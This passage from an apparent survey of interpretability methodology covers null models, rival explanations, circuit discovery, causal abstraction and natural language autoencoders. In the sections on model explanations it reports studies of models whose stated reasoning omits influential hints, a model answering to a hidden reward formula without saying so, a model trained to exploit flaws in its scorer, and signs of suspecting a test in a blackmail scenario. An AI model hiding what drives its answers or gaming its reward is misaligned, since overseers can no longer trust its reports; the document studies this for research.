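This helps explain the high scores. A random transformer still gives the word "bridge" a fairly consistent set of activations, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The label "the word 'bridge'" is then true, and another model can easily use it to predict when the feature is active. But the label describes only the input text, not what training achieved. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did more than detect a word, since it also responded to pictures of the bridge.

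Heap and colleagues show that a high average score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model computes with. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. They note that earlier researchers could tell trained one-layer transformers from random ones by these scores, and they themselves found a clearer gap in the smallest Pythia models.

### Four ways an explanation can fail

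*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such failures into four types:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on chance, such as which sentences the researchers happened to use, or they ran many tests without a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, for instance because researchers looked for features along straight directions and the network stores them in some other way.
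- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** researchers measure one thing and report another, for instance by treating a successful probe as proof that the network uses the information.

The salmon example is an estimation error. The random BERT example has estimation error in the correlations, and also a mismatch if anyone claims that the network computes sentiment. Better statistics and null models can catch many failures of both kinds. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with because collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

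### Two readings of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list and test every candidate explanation.

An even smaller example shows how two explanations can fit the same network. The first neuron computes ReLU(a + b), the second computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. An output above ½ counts as "yes".

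| Inputs a, b | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On one reading, the first neuron is active when at least one input is 1, the second is active when both inputs are 1, and the output combines these into "one but not both". On another reading, the first neuron holds the answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 or 2 for "no", and the output passes it on. Both readings fit every row of the table.

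An intervention can test the two readings. We give the network the inputs 0 and 1 but set the first neuron to 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The first reading predicts "yes", because at least one input still seems to be 1 and the second neuron is inactive. The second reading predicts "no". The output is 2 − 0 = 2, which means "yes", so the second reading is wrong.

Méloux and colleagues found rival explanations of a network that interventions did not distinguish. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested two candidate algorithms as explanations of it. Both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in several different places in the network. The researchers also searched first for circuits that computed XOR on their own, and then interpreted them. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and a single circuit could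 have several valid interpretations.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to tell two explanations apart. A larger task allows more tests, but a larger network also has many more candidate explanations, and it isn't obvious which effect is stronger. The results suggest that researchers may be unable to confirm which explanation is right, but they don't support Saba's argument, because these networks had several semantic explanations.

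### When either of two paths is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of rival explanations. The first is underspecification, which mainly affects methods that only look for correlations. If every positive review in a collection is short, a probe trained on it might be detecting tone or length, and researchers can't tell which from its accuracy on that collection. They can reduce this problem by restricting the kinds of explanation they accept or by using a more varied collection.

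The second is overdetermination, where a network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. In the paper's minimal example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal states, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore outputs X, and either A or B alone would be enough to produce that output.

Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, and researchers look for a circuit by switching parts off, which sets them to 0. If they switch off either A or B, the other still gives the right output, so A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the behaviour perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the pair, but no general rule can choose between A and B, because exchanging them leaves the network exactly as it was.

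The explanations differ in what they predict if someone sets A or B to 1 while X is 0:

| Explanation | Normal output | Output if A is set to 1 | Output if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | X | 1 | 0 |
| Only B matters | X | 0 | 1 |
| Both matter | X | 1 | 1 |
| *The actual network* | *X* | *1* | *1* |

Only the explanation with both paths gets everything right. The general version of this idea defines the risk of an explanation as its average error over a chosen set of questions about the network:

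L(e) = E[D(the network's answer, the answer predicted by e)]

Here D measures the size of each error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest risk. In the example, if the only question is what the network normally outputs, three explanations have a risk of zero. Adding questions about the two interventions leaves only one. As long as some explanation answers every question perfectly, asking more questions can reduce the number of ties but not increase it.

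Overdetermination can also hide a mechanism. If components A and B can each produce an output alone, someone who switches off only A, and then only B, will see no change and might conclude that neither matters. Researchers have found that removing some components of language models changes little because others compensate, which they call the hydra effect.

Yavuz looked for alternatives of this kind in his riddle experiments by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the riddle about *The Lion King*, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. So even when a whole group changes the answer, many of its neurons may be unnecessary.

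Two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern only hints that some alternatives aren't duplicate mechanisms like A and B. If a model barely prefers "Scar", any of many small changes will be enough to switch its answer to "Simba". Yavuz also tested only subsets of 12 neurons that he had already selected, so a subset with no rival among those 12 might still have one elsewhere in the model.

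### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Researchers who look for circuits in larger models must make many choices, such as how to switch off a component and how to measure the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much these choices matter. Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, where two competent analysts should reach the same conclusion.

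He used GPT-2 small and a well-known task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. He took his options for each choice from published software and registered his plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them, the rule for setting a circuit's size selected no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a simple claim about the circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers.

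Two of these analyses picked at random make different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made by 41.1% of analyses, was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is small and mainly in the late layers. For the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections in either circuit were in both.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and circuits that different are unlikely to fit the same description. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of equal size, so the search methods did better than random selection.

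That comparison is an average, though. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, the random circuits agreed more often than the discovered ones, because a large random circuit touches almost every part of the model and so nearly always gets the same description. For the same reason, random circuits look more consistent overall when circuits of all sizes are pooled. A null model can therefore mislead if the measure being compared is too crude.

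Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of examples by chance, so he used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.015, which counts against the idea that the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

However, many of the circuits weren't good explanations. Their accuracy ranged from about 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest. If two circuits barely do the task, a disagreement between them doesn't show that rival explanations can fit equally well. Mahale's results are better evidence that the choice of settings can determine the conclusion than that the model's mechanism can't be identified.

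The study is also limited to one author, one small model and one task. More than half of the combinations gave no circuit, and of those that did, more than half used the same measure out of four. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, but he had not run the new study when he published these results in August 2026.

### Whether the rivals really conflict

Two explanations can both be true if they describe the same mechanism at different levels. For example, a laptop can be described by its voltages or by its program. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they explained the same behaviour at the same level but named different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

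It can take years to find out whether two explanations conflict. The dispute over how networks combine shuffles of cards looked like a choice between matrices and cosets until a third account included parts of both. Similarly, Mahale's small late circuits might be the final steps of a mechanism that his large circuits capture more fully. He cites Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026), who found circuits with different structures that carried out the same computation. The low kappa suggests that this wasn't generally true of his circuits.

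Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for interpretability. Simplicity can rule out contrived rivals, but it is not enough for the network with two paths, where two explanations tie for simplest and each leaves out half of the mechanism.

### Whether more interventions can settle it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what researchers can identify depends on what they can do to a network. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet would show which one it is, but if researchers can only look at the filings and weigh them, the evidence fits either answer.

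They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to show how much each kind of evidence supports. Take a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

1. Do certain activations go together with refusals? If so, a probe can predict a refusal from them.
2. Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? If so, they affect refusals under the conditions tested, but there might be other mechanisms, and a new kind of request might get around this one.
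3. For one particular request that the model wrongly answered, what change would have made it refuse? This is a claim about a single case, and it needn't hold for others.

Joshi and colleagues think researchers often have evidence for one level but make claims at a higher one. For example, finding that a circuit matters doesn't show that it is the only one that matters.

This approach works well when researchers know what to vary, as in the example with A and B, where two extra interventions were enough. In a large model, a second path might become active only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it. More interventions don't guarantee an answer either. The rival algorithms for XOR both passed, and theorists have shown that a very flexible matching method can fit an algorithm even to a random network.

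### Whether a useful explanation has to be the only one

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it is useful. Méloux and colleagues treat this as a reasonable option, where an explanation only has to help people predict or control a network. Joshi and colleagues describe a shift in 2025 towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges research by progress on measurable goals instead of by how well it explains a model's internals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a pragmatic position.

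This is clearly right for some purposes. Anyone who only wants to predict the output of the network with two paths can say "it copies A" or "it copies B" and will never be wrong, as long as nobody interferes with the network. But suppose the output is harmful and an engineer wants to stop it. If she believes that only A matters, she will switch off A, and the harmful output will continue. Believing that only B matters would fail in the same way, so she needs to know that there are two paths.

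Usefulness also has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose a probe on a chatbot's activations catches 90% of harmful requests. That may be worth having, but if a probe on a copy with random weights catches 89%, the chatbot's training has contributed almost nothing, and a simple list of words might do the same job with less computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic position but still calls for null models and margins of error, because tests of usefulness can also produce spurious findings.

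Researchers who believe, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do, that each network has one true explanation have more reason to worry about rival explanations, because they need evidence that rules the rivals out. When they lack that evidence, they can still report every explanation that fits. For the network with two paths, reporting that A alone or B alone would be enough is more informative than reporting either circuit by itself, and the engineer would then know to check both before relying on a fix.

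## Explanations written by language models

A sentence such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" is much easier to read than a list of neurons, and a language model can write thousands of such sentences without help. But a false explanation can read just as well as a true one, as psychologists had already found with people's explanations.

### How people explain their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for their reasons, people may rely on general beliefs about how people decide. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Psychologists call a sincere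 but invented account a confabulation.

Šekrst and Geld mention a 1978 objection that this kind of evidence compares individual reports with effects measured across a group. The stockings study, for example, shows that position influenced many shoppers, but not which ones.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem because the researchers record each person's decision. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people two faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the faces and asked participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and genuine ones.

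Self-reports aren't always invented, though. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) studied choice blindness with a brain-computer interface and found that people's reports reflected both their own decision and the feedback they received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. In the 1980s, Ericsson and Simon distinguished reporting what one is attending to from explaining why one did something. A person adding 36 and 59 can probably report "I'm carrying the 1" more reliably than they can explain why they prefer one face over another.

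### How models describe their own reasoning

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The researchers had instead found two parallel paths inside the model. This mismatch doesn't necessarily involve deception, because the model could have learned to explain addition from texts written by people, while training separately gave it a way to do the sum.

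Haiku gave this account after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. This could be more faithful, because what the model writes becomes part of its input, so later steps can depend on earlier ones, though they don't always. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the chain short or put mistakes into it, and the model often gave the same answer.

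In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought leaves out things that influenced its answer. They asked models questions with and without a hint, and examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. When a model didn't mention the hint, the reasoning it wrote might still have influenced the answer, but a reader would have missed one of the causes.

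Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report a small example from a newer model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The effect depended on details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

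### Labels written by another model

Language models also write many of the labels for neurons and features. OpenAI researchers first automated this in 2023, for neurons in GPT-2, and scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text.

This is a better test than asking people whether a label sounds right, because a wrong prediction lowers the score. However, as the OpenAI researchers acknowledged, the test can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it. If all the instructions in the test texts are recipes, "recipes" and "instructions" will score equally well, and only a text with other instructions, such as a repair manual, would show which label is more accurate.

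### From an activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word's vector and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from only those passages.

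Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a close reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict activations from the descriptions.

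This objective does not require readable English, and when the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text, asked it what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and trained both copies on these guesses before the main training. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the guesses.

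The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

For example, if guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, up from 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training on guesses.

The two copies might have developed a code in which English text stands for something other than its ordinary meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

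### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For the rhyming couplet about a rabbit, the verbalizer quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text never mentions. The errors are usually related to the text's actual subject. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that for the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about other details.

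The four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the source text didn't support, or contradicted, over 75% of the claims from each NLA. In an example from the NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA's description has Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

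That description gets the name wrong but is still useful, because it is right that the text reveals somebody's real name. Lek and colleagues gave descriptions from the released NLAs to another model and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. The model picked correctly at least 96% of the time.

More training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common.

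These figures cover only claims about the text. A description can be true of the activation even if the text doesn't support it, as when the model has already chosen "rabbit" but hasn't written it yet. Safety researchers care most about claims that describe what the model is planning or trying to do, and these are much harder to check.

### Recognising a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to pick out an activation, and a description can provide that even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the woman in the green hat who is waiting for her sister" will help you find someone at a station even if she is actually waiting for a bus.

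In one example, a description makes two claims about a state: that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from the words alone, in which case deleting the second claim would not change the score. If the second claim does change the reconstruction, its effect on the score depends only on whether it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. A false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, could score equally well if its wording had a similar effect on the reconstruction.

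*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that comes close to testing this. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another that started from deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. After the main training, the normal NLA scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the second scored 0.68. Yet only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

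Even in the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word matters a great deal. An NLA that started with only the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which is about the end of the text, reached 0.67. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point, since a few correct details can identify the activation even when the rest of the description is wrong.

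Training removes some useless text. In another experiment, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description the verbalizer learned from. The sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 steps of the main training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can survive training because it helps the reconstructor.

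*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests how well the reconstructor distinguishes true descriptions of an activation from false ones. The right description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with a single claim changed, for instance from "trademark" to "copyright", only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

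That result is barely distinguishable from guessing, since it comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Since most claims from the released NLAs lack support in the text, he may sometimes have compared one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50%. Even so, the result contrasts with the 320 correct matches, as expected if Šekrst and Geld's argument is right.

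Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. When they deleted individual claims about the text, losing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one. But the results were noisy, and false claims related to the text were more useful than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that we should expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right subject, because true claims about a text are usually the closest.

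### Editing the description to change the behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explanations by intervention as well as by reconstruction. For the couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit", they took the NLA's description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave a direction in activation space, which they added to the model's real activation at the line break.

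When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd or broken. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction from the edited description didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

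The direction might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers is more informative because the edit didn't mention the answer the researchers wanted. They changed the description so that even numbers carried a penalty instead of a reward, and changed the activation at a single token to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its situation.

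Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the model's choice, but not that it must be a belief. It could represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of output. Further tests could distinguish between some of these possibilities. For example, the same change should also affect the model's answer to "Which numbers earn a reward?" if the state represents the reward, but not if it represents only a tendency to write even numbers.

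They also point out that the direction carries the meaning of the edit. Adding it to the activation may work like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt, which could change the answer even if the original description were wrong. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the same edit has less effect at places where the model doesn't seem to represent the reward.

The experiments still have some value, because the edited descriptions led to predictions about the model's behaviour that could have failed. But the evidence came from changing the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld suggest that researchers routinely edit a claim about what a state does and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, they would mark the claim as unverified, and if it does, they would test the resulting direction on the model.

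### Using the descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens. They use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

Explanations written by a language model helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

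In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the difference. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum in advance. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were active before the calculator returned anything.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested NLAs in an auditing game, where the correct answer was known. An AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

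This is an improvement, although the agent still failed in most attempts. It is also unclear how much of the information came from the activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and its own weights already contained knowledge of the flaws. The source of a useful clue may not matter to an auditor, but it does matter if someone claims that a particular activation represents the hidden motive.

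In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed more tests with known answers. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B usually identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself. This suggests that its activations contain information that is missing from its answers to direct questions.

Another test concerned unmentioned hints. The researchers marked the right answer to 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong answer to the next one. When Qwen3-8B got that question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then had to determine from the NLA's description whether it had. Performance improved early in training, then levelled off, and changes to the NLA didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about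 what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a 2026 study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model.

The researchers reduced the number of false claims by adding a short phase at the end of training in which another model, acting as a judge, rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only reward claims it can check, so the reduction doesn't show that claims about the model's plans became more accurate.

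Šekrst and Geld think the advice to verify hypotheses fails in the most important cases. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, for example, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model suspected the scenario was artificial, although it never said so. Nobody can directly check whether it did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made test prompts more realistic, and signs of suspicion in the descriptions tended to become rarer. They also strengthened or weakened a direction associated with being tested, and the signs became more or less common as they expected.

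These results show that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that this could be the artificial style of the prompts, or a format typical of benchmarks, rather than a belief about being tested. Experiments could distinguish some of these possibilities. A realistic prompt that openly announces a test should trigger a belief about testing but not a detector of artificial style. The reverse case, an artificial-looking prompt from a real user, could also help tell the two apart.

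## Testing an explanation by intervention and against known answers

The interventions on the "Texas" features and the planned rhymes each tested only one or two states. Causal abstraction extends such tests to a whole algorithm, checking whether a network carries out all of its steps. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present the theory as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, explanations unrelated to what happens inside a network.

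### Transplanting a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that it computes (a + b) + c. If so, some group of neurons holds a + b, and a later layer adds c. We can't test this by looking at the outputs, because the total is the same whatever order the network adds them in.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues use this example to explain interchange interventions in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). We run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). Then we run the base input again, but give the neurons we are testing the activations they had on the source input. If those neurons hold a + b, the network should now compute (4 + 5) + 3 and output 12, which is the wrong total for both inputs.

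These inputs can't show which two numbers the network added first, though. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A source of (2, 4, 7) does separate the possibilities:

| What the neurons hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
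| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares similar hypotheses about a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper uses interchange interventions at each layer to test which numbers the model has added by that layer.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. In the simplest version, each variable has its own group of neurons, and the mapping ignores the remaining neurons. The algorithm has to predict the output of a transplant for every pair of base and source inputs. With single-digit numbers, there are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million pairs. The share of pairs it predicts correctly is the interchange intervention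 accuracy. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls an abstraction exact if this accuracy is 100%, and approximate otherwise.

A small network in Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper shows how much stricter testing by intervention is than checking outputs. Its three neurons compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y), and the output is half their sum. If both inputs are positive, the output is the larger of the two. For example, when x = 5 and y = 3, the neurons compute 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5.

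The paper simplifies this network to a switch, in which the first two neurons record which number is larger and the network outputs that number. The paper presents the switch as a valid abstraction, and it predicts every ordinary output correctly, but it fails an interchange intervention. If we keep the inputs 5 and 3 but replace the first two neurons' activations with those from the inputs 1 and 9, the activations become 0 and 8. The switch then predicts the second number, 3, but the network outputs half of 0 + 8 + 8, which is 8. The prediction is wrong because the two neurons also encode the size of the difference, which the switch leaves out.

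The same researchers also built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes. It answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, which allow 6,561 transplants for each of the two intermediate answers and 531,441 for both together. The network behaved as the algorithm predicted in every case.

Trained networks rarely fit so well. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how one sentence relates logically to another, using sentences with many words such as "every" and "not every". A network based on BERT got 88% right, and an older design got 46%. The BERT network partly followed the steps of the algorithm that had produced the correct labels, while the other network showed no sign of them. Geiger and colleagues offer this as a reply to doubts like Lillicrap and Kording's about explaining complex networks.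 But a partial match leaves part of the network's behaviour unexplained.

### Replacing states that should be equivalent

Interchange interventions usually test whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests whether performance stays the same under every replacement that should not affect it if the explanation is right.

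If some neurons in the adding network hold only a + b, then on the input (1, 2, 3) we can replace their activations with those from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8). The output should still be 6. If the neurons held b + c instead, the output would change to 1 + 0 + 8 = 9. Neurons that play no part in the explanation can take their activations from any input.

Researchers make all these replacements together, on many inputs, and measure how much of the performance remains. Suppose the loss is 1 for the intact network, 5 if every activation comes from a random input, and 2 after scrubbing. The explanation then recovers 75% of the performance, because scrubbing adds 1 unit of loss and full randomisation adds 4.

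Causal scrubbing can expose an explanation that leaves out something the network needs, but a good score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. The score is an average, so if the replacements make the network worse on some inputs and better on others, the effects may cancel out. A complete printout of the network's arithmetic also passes, because it allows no replacements. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation is much simpler than the network.

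### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit is a weaker explanation than an algorithm, because it may only list the components that matter. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. They studied GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John that Mahale later used, and scored the model by how much higher its logit was for the right name than for the wrong one.

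- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone scores about as well as the whole model. This is narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense, because it compares only the results.
- **Completeness:** if we remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, the two still score about the same, whichever components we choose.
- **Minimality:** every component matters. For each one, there is some set of other components whose removal from the circuit makes this component's removal change the score a lot.

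The network with two paths, where A or B alone is enough to produce the output, shows why faithfulness isn't sufficient. The circuit containing only A is faithful but incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit fails while the network keeps working. The circuit containing A and B is complete. It is also minimal, because once either one is removed, removing the other changes the output. Adding an unused component C would break minimality, since removing C never changes the output.

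Wang and colleagues' circuit contained 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and reached 87% of the whole model's average score of 3.56. Some of its heads were backups that took over when the researchers removed the heads that normally supply the name.

Completeness is much harder to check. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried random ones and searched for subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model performing differently. The search found some that produced large differences. So although the circuit accounts for most of the model's normal performance on this task, it doesn't account for everything the model can do when some of those heads are removed.

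A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the components outside it. They can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a different prompt. Suppose a model scores 3 on one prompt, with 1 coming from component P and 2 from component Q, and Q contributes 2 on every prompt. If we test a circuit containing only P and set Q to zero, the circuit gets 1 out of 3, or 33%. If we set Q to its average instead, Q still contributes 2, and the same circuit gets 100%.

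Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores for published circuits are very sensitive to choices like this. The scores also depend on whether researchers remove whole components or only the connections between them. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly reflects the researchers' method, and that the method determines what task the circuit has to perform. In the example, setting Q to its average tests which components respond to differences between prompts, while setting it to zero tests which components the score depends on. Both tests are reasonable, but readers can't tell which one a percentage comes from unless researchers report the method.

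### A transplant along an unused path

Since features often lie along directions rather than in single neurons, researchers also transplant only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a transplant can produce the expected result for the wrong reason.

One example is a network that outputs its input, x, and has three hidden neurons. The first and third neurons equal x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first neuron has no effect on the output. For an input of 1 the neurons are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

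Now suppose we transplant the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The position along it is the average of the two neurons, which is 0.5 for the input 1 and 2.5 for the input 5. To move the network's state for the input 1 to 2.5 along this direction, we add 2 to each of the two neurons and get (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the direction held x. But the first neuron isn't connected to the output, the second varies only when we intervene, and in normal use the output depends only on the third.

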